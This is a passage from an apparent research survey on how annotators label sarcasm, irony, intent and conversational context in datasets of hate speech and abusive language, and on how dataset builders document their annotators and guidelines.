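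Readers missed the sarcasm in 26 of the 87 tweets that authors had meant sarcastically (30%). Of the 111 tweets that readers called sarcastic, authors had meant 50 sincerely (45%). This second error rate would probably be higher for ordinary posts, because sarcasm is less common in them. It made up 19% of these tweets, while *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) cites estimates that its usual share is 8–12%. If readers were equally good at spotting sarcasm when it made up 10% of posts, about 63% of the posts they called sarcastic would be sincere.

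The readers also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs. The table implies a kappa of about 0.51 between the majority label and the author's label. The majority matched the author better than two readers matched each other, partly because a majority label is steadier than one person's. Readers clearly recover part of what authors mean, so Oprea and Magdy go too far when they conclude that nobody should trust outside labels for sarcasm. But nearly half of the positive labels are wrong, which is a serious problem for a project that needs to know what authors meant.

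The labels authors give their own tweets have weaknesses too. People chose which tweets to submit and may have misremembered what they meant. They also had no reason to lie about a harmless joke, whereas someone whose sarcastic post insulted an ethnic group might well claim to have been mocking racists.

Using hashtags to find out what authors meant is easier than asking them, but less reliable. Oprea and Magdy examined an older dataset whose annotators had labelled tweets with the sarcasm hashtags removed. The annotators labelled 58% of the tweets that had carried such a hashtag as non-sarcastic. Some of those tweets may have been about sarcasm without being sarcastic, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" None of the tweets in iSarcasm contained a sarcasm hashtag, so a classifier trained on hashtagged tweets may learn from an unusual kind of sarcasm.

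Jang and Frassinelli collected sarcasm labels from both the writers and outside readers of the same texts in the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, one of the datasets in the Learning With Disagreements competition. Participants imagined everyday situations with someone called Steve, such as receiving a watering can from him when they own no plants, and typed a reply. They rated how sarcastic their own replies were only after answering everything, and other people then rated the same replies. The writers called 31% of the replies sarcastic, and the outside readers 34%. Classifiers did consistently better when trained on the readers' labels than on the writers'. This would be expected if writers know things about their replies that aren't in the text, because classifiers and outside readers have only the text.

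An author's other posts can supply some of what is missing. In their earlier paper, Oprea and Magdy trained a model on people's previous tweets without showing it the tweet it had to classify. It reached an F1 of up to 0.922 when predicting whether the author had added a sarcasm-related hashtag. On a smaller dataset labelled by outside annotators, the best such model reached only 0.546, but it reached 0.827 when the researchers replaced those labels with the hashtags. A person's history therefore seems to predict whether they mark a tweet as sarcastic much better than whether readers see it as sarcastic. Some of the success with hashtags may come from recognising people who use them often.

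### Readers against other readers

In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues studied how much readers differ in judging irony. They collected 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit, in equal numbers from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Seventy-four annotators from the same countries judged whether the replies were ironic, with about five labels per pair. Annotators disagreed on 2,010 pairs, about two thirds. The majority called 649 replies ironic and 2,118 not ironic, and the annotators tied on the other 233.

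Frenda and colleagues also measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label. Average kappa was 0.493 for white annotators and 0.414 for Asian annotators, a statistically significant gap. The gap between Irish and Indian annotators was similar (0.500 and 0.413) but fell just short of significance. Men and women had almost the same average. The team compared many groups, and in a pool of 74 people, gaps like these could easily come from a few individuals, so the results are at most suggestive evidence that majority voting underrepresents particular groups.

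Some of the disagreement may also come from carelessness. The team hid simple instructions such as "please reply yes" among the questions to catch inattentive annotators, but each question had a 1% chance of being such a check, so an annotator who labelled 200 exchanges would see about two. The pass mark was 50%, so someone clicking at random would have a 75% chance of passing two checks. The software never showed anyone the same exchange twice, so the researchers couldn't measure how often annotators would have contradicted themselves.

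MultiPICo extends this design to nine languages, with 18,778 exchanges and 94,342 labels from 506 annotators. Its English part, with 2,999 exchanges and 74 annotators, is evidently EPIC with one exchange missing, so the two datasets don't provide independent evidence about English. Overall, annotators used the label "ironic" 32% of the time.

### Measuring polarisation

Casola and colleagues asked whether annotators split along social lines. They used a polarisation index by Akhtar and colleagues, which is high when members of each group agree with one another but the annotators as a whole don't:

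P = (1/k) × [a(G₁) + … + a(Gₖ)] × (1 − a(G))

Here k is the number of groups, a(G₁) to a(Gₖ) are the levels of agreement within each group, and a(G) is the agreement among all annotators of the exchange. Agreement is a chi-square statistic divided by the number of labels. For a yes-or-no question, this simplifies to

a = (share who say "ironic" − share who say "not ironic")²

so it is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the annotators split evenly. Casola and colleagues' paper prints the agreement formula as one minus this value, but that version doesn't produce the paper's own examples. Balestrucci and colleagues, who reuse the index, give the version above.

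In one of Casola and colleagues' examples, two women said that a reply cursing Zeus was not ironic and two men said that it was. Each group agreed completely and the four annotators split evenly, so the index is 1. Most exchanges are less tidy. Suppose that two of three women call a reply ironic and both men call it sincere:

- Agreement among the women is (2/3 − 1/3)² = 0.11.
- Agreement among the men is 1.
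- Agreement among all five is (2/5 − 3/5)² = 0.04.
- The index is ½ × (0.11 + 1) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.53.

That looks like a clear split between men and women, although one of the women sided with the men. The index is high partly because two people often agree by chance. There are ten ways to divide the same five answers into groups of three and two. The index averages 0.29 across all ten and is at least 0.53 for four of them. A single value is therefore very weak evidence about gender.

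Casola and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the real groups with random groups of the same sizes. These are their averages for four of the languages:

| | Gender: real | Gender: random | Generation: real | Generation: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Spanish | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Dutch | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

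The real groups nearly always scored higher than the random ones, which suggests that social background has some effect on how people read irony. But the gaps are tiny. Across all nine languages and six traits, only the gaps for ethnicity in French and Dutch were above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Casola and colleagues warn that those groups were very uneven. The paper reports the gaps as percentages of the random value, which makes them look larger. For example, it reports the English gap for generation, which is 0.04, as 16.9%.

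The index is especially uninformative about nationality in English. Five annotators from five countries usually means one person per country, and a group of one has no disagreement within it. The index then measures how much the five people disagreed, whatever their nationalities, so the real and random values are almost the same (0.26 and 0.25). Dataset builders are unlikely to remove much of the disagreement about irony by balancing the annotator pool by age or gender, because most of it is between individuals.

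### Reconstructing the claim first

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) required annotators to label the author's meaning. Its dataset has 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. The entries concern Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees. Annotators labelled each entry for sarcasm and, separately, for hate speech. If an entry was sarcastic, they had to work out the claim behind it and then decide whether that claim was hateful.

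One entry, under a title asking whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, reads "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world." The writer is mocking the question, so the annotators labelled the entry sarcastic but not hateful. Under a title about an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians, another writer asks whether people tired of war shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The words are sympathetic, but the annotators took the intended claim to be hostile and labelled the entry hate speech. Neither entry would be labelled hateful under the literal rule.

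Three native speakers labelled the entries independently and reached an alpha of 0.755 for hate speech, above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, and 0.659 for sarcasm, just below it. Both scores are high for this field. The higher score for hate speech suggests that people can agree that a claim is hostile without agreeing on whether it is phrased sarcastically.

It is hard to tell how much the rule contributed to these scores, because nobody labelled the same entries without it. Two of the three annotators wrote the paper, and the third was a student in the same laboratory, so they probably shared an understanding that outside annotators would lack. The team also looked for entries in which hate and sarcasm were clear enough to label reliably, and 52% of the final entries are hateful. In a random sample of posts, the cases would be less clear and hateful posts would be rarer, which would lower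 alpha.

The researchers then tested hate speech detectors on the entries. They trained four classifiers, based on two language models and two existing Turkish datasets, and also gave the task to GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 without any training examples:

| | Recall, not sarcastic | Recall, sarcastic | Precision, not sarcastic | Precision, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained classifiers (range) | 0.66–0.82 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.51–0.75 |
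| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The four trained classifiers missed most of the sarcastic hate. All four missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic entries that the annotators had labelled hateful, often because the hostility took the form of approval or mock praise. GPT-4.1 found far more of the sarcastic hate but also flagged harmless sarcasm, much of it political criticism. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 26% of the harmless entries without sarcasm and 55% of the harmless sarcastic ones. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3.

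The classifiers' low recall may reflect how their training data was labelled rather than an inability to recognise sarcasm. The annotators of that data may have followed a different rule from the test's, and if they labelled the literal words, the classifiers learned to do the same. The test can't distinguish a classifier that fails to recognise sarcasm from one that has learned a different definition of hate speech. If dataset builders wrote down their rule on irony, others could tell the two apart.

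### How far a rule can help

Written rules can settle whose meaning counts, what to do when a post could be either sincere or ironic, and whether mocking bigots is acceptable. Without a rule, two annotators could understand the post about the van in the same way but label it differently, because one judged the words and the other judged the point the author was making. Training would not reveal that difference unless someone asked the annotators about it.

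Rules are less effective at getting annotators to label the same texts as ironic. For *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a sarcasm dataset in an African language with few such resources, three annotators using the same guidelines labelled 41%, 46% and 31% of the texts sarcastic. Interviews afterwards showed that all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but differed in how much evidence they needed before using the label. Dataset builders can narrow this gap by requiring annotators to point to a specific clash between the words and the situation, much as Van Hee and colleagues do, but subtle irony will then be labelled sincere, including the kind that people use to hide abuse.

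Rules also can't supply facts that the post leaves out. Whether the post about the van is sexist may depend on who wrote it, so an annotator who follows the author's-meaning rule can still guess wrong. Builders should let annotators answer "can't tell". They can also ask annotators to state the post's claim in plain words, such as "women park badly", before asking whether it is abusive. If two annotators then disagree, their written claims will show whether they read the post differently or judged the same reading differently.

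An experiment could measure how much each rule achieves. Researchers would ask volunteers to express an assigned mild claim, such as "women park badly" or "people who say women park badly are fools", either plainly or ironically. Because the researchers assign the claims, they don't have to rely on the volunteers to be truthful about what they meant. They would then randomly split strangers into three groups, each using a different rule to label the posts. The strangers would write down the claim they thought each post made, then read the assigned claim and label the post again.

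Metin and Keküllüoğlu's rule would have passed a real test if strangers using it agreed with one another and identified the assigned claims. If they agreed but often named the wrong claim, a platform using the rule would consistently punish people for things they hadn't meant. If they still disagreed after reading the claim in plain words, the disagreement had a cause other than irony, and better instructions about sarcasm would not resolve it.

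## Labelling intent and using context

Many definitions of abuse depend on what the writer meant, even when nobody is being ironic. For example, a stranger might reply "Go back where you came from, then" to drive an immigrant off a website, while a friend might write it to tease someone who has moved from Lagos to Manchester and keeps complaining about the rain. If abuse requires an intention to harm, only the stranger's reply is abusive, but an annotator who sees the sentence by itself can't know who wrote it.

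### Intent in definitions and policies

Wang, Koneru and colleagues compared platform policies with the datasets researchers use to train abuse detectors in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024). A journal version, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, followed in 2025. They are a different team from Wang, Caines and Hutchings, who surveyed 135 datasets.

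Kennedy and colleagues define hate speech as language that "intends to attack the dignity of a group of people". The definition behind the Davidson corpus also refers to intent. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) summarises the codebook of another hate speech dataset, whose builders defined hate as intentional but acknowledged that intent can be hard to infer. Other definitions leave intent out. The definition used for HateCheck, a set of test posts, is abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to it.

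Platform policies also differ in how they treat intent. In May 2024, Instagram let users share hate speech to challenge it, but asked them to make that purpose clear. TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does" attack people for a protected attribute, so a post could break the rule even if the user had no bad intention. The passage Wang, Koneru and colleagues quote from Twitter's rules is weaker evidence, because it describes "hateful entities", such as organisations that promote hateful conduct, rather than individual posts.

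A definition that clearly requires intent can still leave open what counts as intent. According to the preprint, intent in law can mean purpose, where someone wants a result, or knowledge, where someone expects the result and doesn't care. Someone who posts "Go back where you came from" at strangers for a laugh may not want to hurt them but know that it will. Annotators told only to look for "intended" harm have to decide for themselves whether this counts. They may also have to decide whose intent matters, since the person who shares a hateful post may be condemning it.

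### What annotators get to see

Wang, Koneru and colleagues searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that introduced an English abuse dataset with text from a widely used platform and described how annotators labelled it. They found 42. One researcher recorded whether each paper's guidelines mentioned intent, whether annotators saw any context and whether they had to name the target. A second researcher checked these records against the papers.

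Guidelines for 20 of the datasets mentioned intent, annotators for 15 saw some context, and annotators for 14 named the target. Only three datasets met all three conditions, one of them the Contextual Abuse Dataset. Combining the first two columns of the preprint's list gives this breakdown:

| | Conversation shown | Only other details shown, such as a profile or image | Post alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
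| Guidelines mention intent | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Guidelines don't mention intent | 4 | 3 | 15 | 22 |

In 12 of the 20 datasets whose definitions or instructions referred to intent, annotators could judge it only from the post. Even 20 is a generous count, because one use of the word anywhere in the guidelines was enough for a dataset to be included. Vidgen and Derczynski found that most of the 63 datasets in their review had no explicit guidance on intent. Davidson and colleagues told their workers to think about the context in which a tweet might have appeared, though the workers saw only the tweet. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* points out that this risks making the labels more subjective, since each worker imagines a different conversation.

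Wang, Koneru and colleagues propose a list of questions that dataset builders should answer before annotation starts and then publish. The list has three parts:

- **What annotators receive:** the definitions and scope of abuse, the categories and how to apply them, the context, and whether the instructions match the platform's policy.
- **What annotators answer:** whether the post contains abusive or offensive language, whether there is identifiable intent behind spreading it, and who the initiators and targets are.
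- **What builders report:** when they collected and labelled the data, who the annotators were, how far they agreed, and which posts they disagreed about and why.

The questions would expose the mismatch in the table above, but they don't specify what evidence of intent annotators should look for. Annotators also decide whether the language is abusive before they decide whether there was intent. That order can't work if the definition makes intent part of abuse.

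### Abusive or merely offensive

Some researchers use intent to separate abusive language from offensive language. In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (2020), Caselli, Basile and colleagues compared published definitions of the two. They found that definitions of abuse stress the speaker's intention, while definitions of offensiveness stress the words and the receiver's reaction.

They tested the distinction on an existing dataset of 14,100 tweets, 4,640 of which crowdworkers had labelled offensive because they contained profanity or a targeted insult. Under the new definition, 1,713 of the 4,640 (37%) were not abusive. The other 9,460 tweets were all labelled not abusive, so the team probably didn't re-examine them, and any veiled abuse that the crowdworkers missed would still be mislabelled.

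The guidelines are a decision tree that mostly replaces intent with things annotators can see. Annotators check whether the tweet has a target, whether it uses profanity or a command against that target, and whether the hostile words are only a quotation. If the tweet can't be understood without its context, they mark it not abusive. In one such tweet, the writer tells someone they are missed, using a word that is often an insult to women.

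Three of the researchers labelled 100 tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. Two of them agreed on 88 tweets, but the third agreed with one of them on only 67 and with the other on only 70. After discussing their disagreements, they labelled the same tweets again and kappa rose to 0.86, though such discussions inflate the score. The hardest tweets to label were sarcastic, used mild insults such as "weirdo", or expressed a strong opinion that one annotator took as an attack.

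Citing this work, Yin and Zubiaga conclude that experts can tell abusive from offensive language but crowdworkers often confuse the two. In the dataset by Founta and colleagues, the two labels overlapped so much that the builders merged them. But Yin and Zubiaga note that the dataset's definition of "abusive" didn't mention intention, so its crowdworkers had no chance to apply the distinction. The experts had written the guidelines themselves, and nobody has yet shown that trained outsiders can make the distinction. Dataset builders also use the words inconsistently. Under the guidelines in *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020), for example, a tweet that contains offensive words can count as clean because of the user's intention.

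The distinction changes what a classifier learns. Caselli and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and another on the new ones, then tested both on a separate hate speech dataset. The average F1 was 0.528 for the first model and 0.591 for the second. The second model found fewer of the hateful tweets (51%, compared with 71%) but recognised far more of the harmless ones (67%, compared with 40%).

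### Relabelling 8,000 tweets with their conversations

Showing annotators the conversation is the obvious way to give them evidence of intent. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, measured how this affected the labels of 8,018 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset, all of which replied to or followed at least one other tweet. Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet after reading the tweets before it. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets again without seeing the conversation. Majority vote decided each label.

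Annotators labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they saw them without the conversation, and 800 (10%) when they saw them with it. At least 672 labels therefore changed, and more if some tweets went from not abusive to abusive. In one case, a user swore and announced that they were hanging up. This looks aggressive on its own, but the user was playing along with someone who had joked about making an angry phone call.

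Menini and colleagues report that the longer the conversation, the fewer tweets annotators called abusive. Their counts show that this is only partly an effect of reading more:

| Earlier tweets in the conversation | Tweets | Abusive, seen alone | Abusive, seen in context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2–5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

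Workers labelled tweets from long conversations as abusive less often, even when they saw the tweets alone. But the relative drop in abusive labels when workers also saw the conversation was larger for longer conversations, so the extra tweets may have made some difference.

Profanity explains much of the change. The correlation between a tweet containing a listed swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 when workers saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw it in context. Workers who saw only the tweet apparently treated swearing as a sign of abuse, while those who also saw the conversation could tell that many of the people swearing were friends.

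The sample may exaggerate the effect of context. When the team downloaded the dataset in 2019, 55% of the harmless tweets were still online but only 38% of the hateful and abusive ones, and the missing tweets may have been those that people would judge abusive in any context. The labels are also noisy. Menini and colleagues report a Randolph's kappa of 0.713 for the labels made in context, but their figures imply a Fleiss' kappa between 0.24 and 0.49.

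The researchers then trained classifiers on both sets of labels. A BERT model that saw only the tweet and was trained on labels made without context had an average F1 of 0.893. One that also saw the conversation and was trained on labels made in context reached at most 0.766, and its F1 for abusive tweets was 0.572 or less, compared with 0.826 for the first model. The gap remained after they gave both models equal numbers of abusive and harmless tweets.

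*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites this drop as proof that simply adding context can harm a classifier. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the labels changed along with the input. Labels that follow swear words are easy to predict, so the first model's high score may have more to do with its labels than with the value of context. A fair test would also train a model on the tweet alone, using the labels made in context.

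Conversational context can help classifiers detect abusive language. *Graphically Speaking* describes a model that uses the reply structure of Reddit threads in the Contextual Abuse Dataset. It outperformed models given only the comment and models given the thread as one run of text.

### Does context always make posts look milder?

Later work confirms that context changes labels, but not always in the same direction. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos and colleagues (2021) had people relabel comments from news sites. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares the new and original labels for 9,903 replies. Raters who saw the comment being answered called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while the original raters, who hadn't seen it, called 7.2% toxic. The drop is steeper than in Menini and colleagues' study, but the two sets of labels came from different raters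 in separate projects.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, found the opposite in a much smaller test of 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly to toxic, when annotators saw the previous comment and the discussion title.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides the most recent evidence on whether context makes labels more or less toxic. The researchers took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups and had a language model write a harmful and a benign conversation around each. Discarding poor conversations left 4,302 posts in context. Americans rated the posts first alone and then in context. Context tended to change labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for the other five groups. Because the researchers had both kinds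 of conversation generated, the direction depends partly on which ones they kept. The results show that context can change a label either way, but not which way real conversations usually change it.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that context corrects whatever mistake readers would make from the text alone. Without context, tweets full of friendly swearing look worse than they are, and some abusive posts look harmless. Annotators of the Contextual Abuse Dataset needed the conversation to recognise a third of the abusive entries, such as a comment reading "No u" in a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult. Gao and Huang (2017), in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, give the example of a comment in broken Spanish about having no beer without work. Readers can recognise it as a slur on Latino immigrants only if they know that it appeared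 under a news story about work requirements for food stamps.

Context matters most for telling hate from opposition to hate. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) compares the labels crowdworkers gave comments when they could and couldn't see the comment being answered. Of the comments labelled hateful under one condition, 57% had the same label under the other. For comments labelled as opposing hate, the figure was 26%. Some of those labels would have changed anyway, since crowdworkers often disagree about identical material.

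### Five ways to deal with intent

Suppose that the invented reply answers the post "Day 40 in Manchester and still no sun. I miss Lagos." Dataset builders have at least five ways of labelling it:

| Option | What annotators do | Label for the reply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop intent from the definition | Decide whether the words tell someone to leave because of their origin | Abusive | Teasing between friends counts as abuse |
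| Label apparent intent | Decide whether the writer seems to mean it | Probably abusive, if they see only the reply | Annotators guess, and guess differently |
| Show more context | Read the earlier post and any other exchanges between the two | Not abusive if they are clearly friends | More reading, less privacy, missing posts |
| Ask the author | Record the author's explanation | Whatever the author claims | Hostile authors can lie |
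| Allow "can't tell" | Choose it when the evidence runs out | Can't tell | Fewer usable labels |

Ignoring intent makes sense for software that protects readers, because an insult can hurt whatever its author meant. The guidelines for *ToxiREX* define a comment as toxic if it "might be (perceived as) potentially toxic", which doesn't depend on the author's intent. Annotators may still need to see the conversation, because the person from Lagos will read the reply differently if it comes from a friend rather than a stranger. This broad definition also covers reclaimed slurs unless the guidelines exempt them.

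Apparent intent is closer to what platforms with intent-based rules have to judge. *xList-Hate* (2026) splits it into whether the speaker seems to endorse the hateful message, rather than quoting or mocking it, and how a reasonable member of the targeted group would be affected. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of requests to AI systems, annotators wrote one sentence describing what the user seemed to want. As with irony, such sentences help builders see why annotators disagree. Builders should call the label "apparent intent" so that nobody mistakes it for a fact about the author.

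More context takes annotators longer to read, and they don't always use it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers several earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore them. The team settled on showing the previous comment and the title. To make workers read the previous comment, they asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic compared with the one being labelled. Xenos and colleagues found that context makes no difference to most posts, so dataset builders can also save effort by showing it only where it matters. The tool behind *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) recorded when annotators consulted the context, so later users can see which sentences needed it.

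Wang, Koneru and colleagues warn that context may lower agreement because people interpret it differently, but little of the available evidence supports this. Gao and Huang's two annotators read whole threads and reached a kappa of 0.98, though only after long discussions in training. In *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in tweets, annotators were shown part of the conversation and looked again at 83 replies whose purpose had been unclear. A majority agreed on a purpose for about 80% of them, but no group labelled the replies again without the conversation, so some of the gain may be due to chance. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), two annotators who had read the ten previous messages gave 97.2% of Instagram messages the same label, though much of that agreement may be on ordinary chat.

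Asking people what they meant works for harmless sarcasm, but people accused of abuse have a reason to lie. Wang, Koneru and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users about their purpose when they post. An answer given before any complaint would be better evidence than one given afterwards, although an abusive user could still claim to be joking.

A "can't tell" label works with any of the other options. It is better than Caselli and colleagues' default of "not abusive", which mixes unclear cases with harmless ones. The label needs a narrow meaning, though. In the forum dataset, annotators used one "skip" label both for sentences with too little information and for sentences not in English, and a researcher studying ambiguity would want only the first kind.

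### Settling the choice

Whether to label intent depends on the purpose of the dataset. A platform that hides posts to protect readers can ignore intent, but one that bans people for abuse should consider whether they meant it, because a ban punishes a person. Where intent matters, dataset builders need to know how much context annotators must see before more context stops changing their labels.

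An experiment could measure this with real conversations by randomly assigning annotators to see a post alone, with the previous message, or with the whole thread and the author's recent posts. Two separate groups would work under each condition, to show how much labels vary when the material is the same. Everyone would judge whether the post would hurt its target and whether the writer meant it to. If the answers about intent stopped changing after one previous message, showing annotators longer threads would waste money. If annotators who had read the whole thread and the author's recent posts still disagreed about intent, dataset builders should use a "can't tell" label or stop labelling intent, because more reading wouldn't help. Training classifiers on each set of labels, with and without the conversation as input, would also answer the question that Menini and colleagues' experiment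 left open.

### Accusations that may be false

Calumniation, or false accusation, raises a similar difficulty. An annotator who reads "My neighbour steals from the food bank" can't know whether it is true, whether the writer believes it, or whether either should affect the label. Caselli and colleagues' annotators applied the label "implicit abuse" to a tweet whose writer wondered how many children a man had molested, and the tweet doesn't show whether he had been convicted of anything.

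Vidgen and Derczynski found only two datasets with labels for calumniation, one in Greek and one in Croatian and Slovene. They ask whether a damaging claim is less abusive if it is true. They also warn that software combining abuse detection with fact-checking would make errors in both tasks and might be unusable. Dataset builders can avoid this problem by labelling how an accusation treats its target and checking its truth separately.

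## Documenting annotators, guidelines and labels

People who use a dataset can't tell from labels such as "abusive" and "not abusive" whether the annotators read whole conversations or single comments, or whether they followed thirty pages of rules or none. They have to rely on the documentation the builders published with the dataset, which is often sparse.

### How much builders report

When Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets in 2020, they counted how many gave information about annotators and guidelines:

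| | Nothing | A little | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 27 | 24 | 12 |
| Annotation guidelines | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Papers that gave "a little" information might say only that the annotators were native speakers, or give a heavily shortened summary of the guidelines. None of the 63 datasets had systematic information on whether annotators had suffered or seen online abuse.

In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for 78 of 135 datasets (58%). Builders of 33 datasets reported annotators' ages, 33 reported their gender and 32 their language, but only three reported their political leanings. Seven described annotators' experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. These figures don't show that reporting has become worse since 2020, because the 135 datasets include many older ones and the two teams didn't count quite the same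 things.

The best evidence on recent practice covers language processing as a whole. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers explained how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but they released guidelines for only 34.1%, gave annotators' language skills for 24.0% and described training for 18.7%. Reporting was no better overall in papers on subjective topics such as hate speech. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it improved more slowly after the checklist was introduced.

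These percentages are approximate, because it can be hard to tell what a paper reports. To check the language model, the team had people read 61 papers. They dropped 20 in which the readers couldn't determine how many annotation tasks there were or found too many complicated ones. On the other 41, the readers' agreement was only 0.585 (alpha), and one thing they found hard to judge was whether guidelines were available. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper, much more than it would have cost the original projects to record the same facts.

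### Data statements

The best-known form for this documentation is the data statement. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) modelled it on how psychologists and medical researchers describe the people they study. It covers why the builders chose the texts, the variety of language, who wrote and annotated the texts, the situation in which they were written, and their genre and topics. The builders publish a long version with the dataset, and anyone who uses the dataset includes a summary of 60 to 100 words in their own paper.

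One of their two examples describes Waseem and Hovy's tweets, including the labels that Waseem later collected from activists and crowd workers. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television show, which was one of the main topics of the sexist tweets. Of the 16 activists, 15 were native speakers of Danish. According to the statement, nothing is known about the 1,065 crowd workers except where they lived. A developer who reads the statement can foresee two problems that are not visible in the labels. A classifier may learn to treat talk about the show as a sign of sexism, and the activists may have missed some Australian slang.

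McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, describe the current version of the form, which has 17 parts. The additions include version numbers, known limitations, ethical review, plans for maintenance, and links to the guidelines and agreement scores. McMillan-Major and Bender also ask for a description of the people who wrote the guidelines, and they advise builders to draft the statement before collecting any data, since some facts, such as annotators' first languages, take planning to gather.

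*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for documenting crowdsourced datasets, covering how the task is worded, who the annotators are and how they were chosen, which platform is used, and how the labels are analyzed and the data released. In its worked example, the creators of an imaginary toxicity dataset recruit people who have experienced online harassment and reject anyone who doesn't label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. If they reported only the annotators' ages and genders, they would leave out both decisions, and someone using the dataset later could mistake the labels for the opinions of ordinary users.

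The questions also cover pay, which affects how carefully people work and who signs up. Builders should report pay per hour, with unpaid time included in the hours. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, in which the median wage fell from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour once the researchers counted unpaid work. The checklist in *HatePRISM* (2025), a study of hate speech policies and datasets, also covers pay, along with therapy for annotators.

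### What to publish

Taken together, these forms and Vidgen and Derczynski's advice give the following list:

| Item | What a later user can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Languages, country and traits that matter for the task | Whether annotators were likely to understand the posts. Annotators from Venezuela labelled the English tweets of Founta and colleagues |
| Expertise and training | Whether "expert" means a scholar of prejudice or a computer science student |
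| Personal experience of abuse | Whether the labels include the judgement of people whom abusers target |
| Recruitment, screening and pay | Who could take part, whom the builders turned away, and how much haste to expect |
| Guidelines, with every version | Which rule each label followed, including the rules on irony and intent |
| Screenshots of the interface | What annotators saw and in what order they answered, since layout can change labels |
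| Number of labels per text | Whether a majority means two people out of three or eleven out of twenty |
| Each annotator's labels | Who disagreed, and what a different way of merging would give |
| How the builders settled disagreements | Whether a label comes from a vote, a discussion or one person's decision |

McMillan-Major and Bender ask for version numbers for the dataset and the data statement, and a link to the guidelines. If the builders changed the guidelines partway through labeling, they should also record which version each label followed.

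Builders can release labels in more or less detail. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels, shown here for the post "I hate boomers", which Ana and Chloe called hateful and Ben, Dev and Ema didn't:

| What the builders release | Entry for the post | What a user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| One merged label | Not hateful | The majority's view |
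| Counts | 2 hateful, 3 not | That people disagreed |
| Labels under random identifiers | Annotators 1 and 3: hateful; 2, 4 and 5: not | Whether annotators 1 and 3 are strict about everything |
| The same labels with annotators' traits | Annotators 1 and 3 are over 60 | Whether older annotators object more often to attacks on their generation |

Davidson and colleagues released label counts for their corpus, which can't be used to trace one worker's habits. Prabhakaran and colleagues used labels linked to annotator identifiers to show that, in a dataset about emotions, the majority label for "disgust" agreed very poorly (kappa below 0.3) with 27 of the 82 annotators. In a dataset about sentiment that also included annotators' traits, they found that majority labels matched white annotators slightly better than Black annotators (average kappa 0.42 and 0.37). Nobody outside the projects could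 have checked either result if the builders had released only merged labels.

### An invented record

A useful record can be short. This one describes an imaginary dataset built with a rule about religious hate speech like the one discussed earlier:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | 8,000 English comments about religion from a British regional news site, found by keyword, March to June 2025 |
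| Purpose | Training software to flag hate speech against religious groups. Unsuitable for measuring how common it is |
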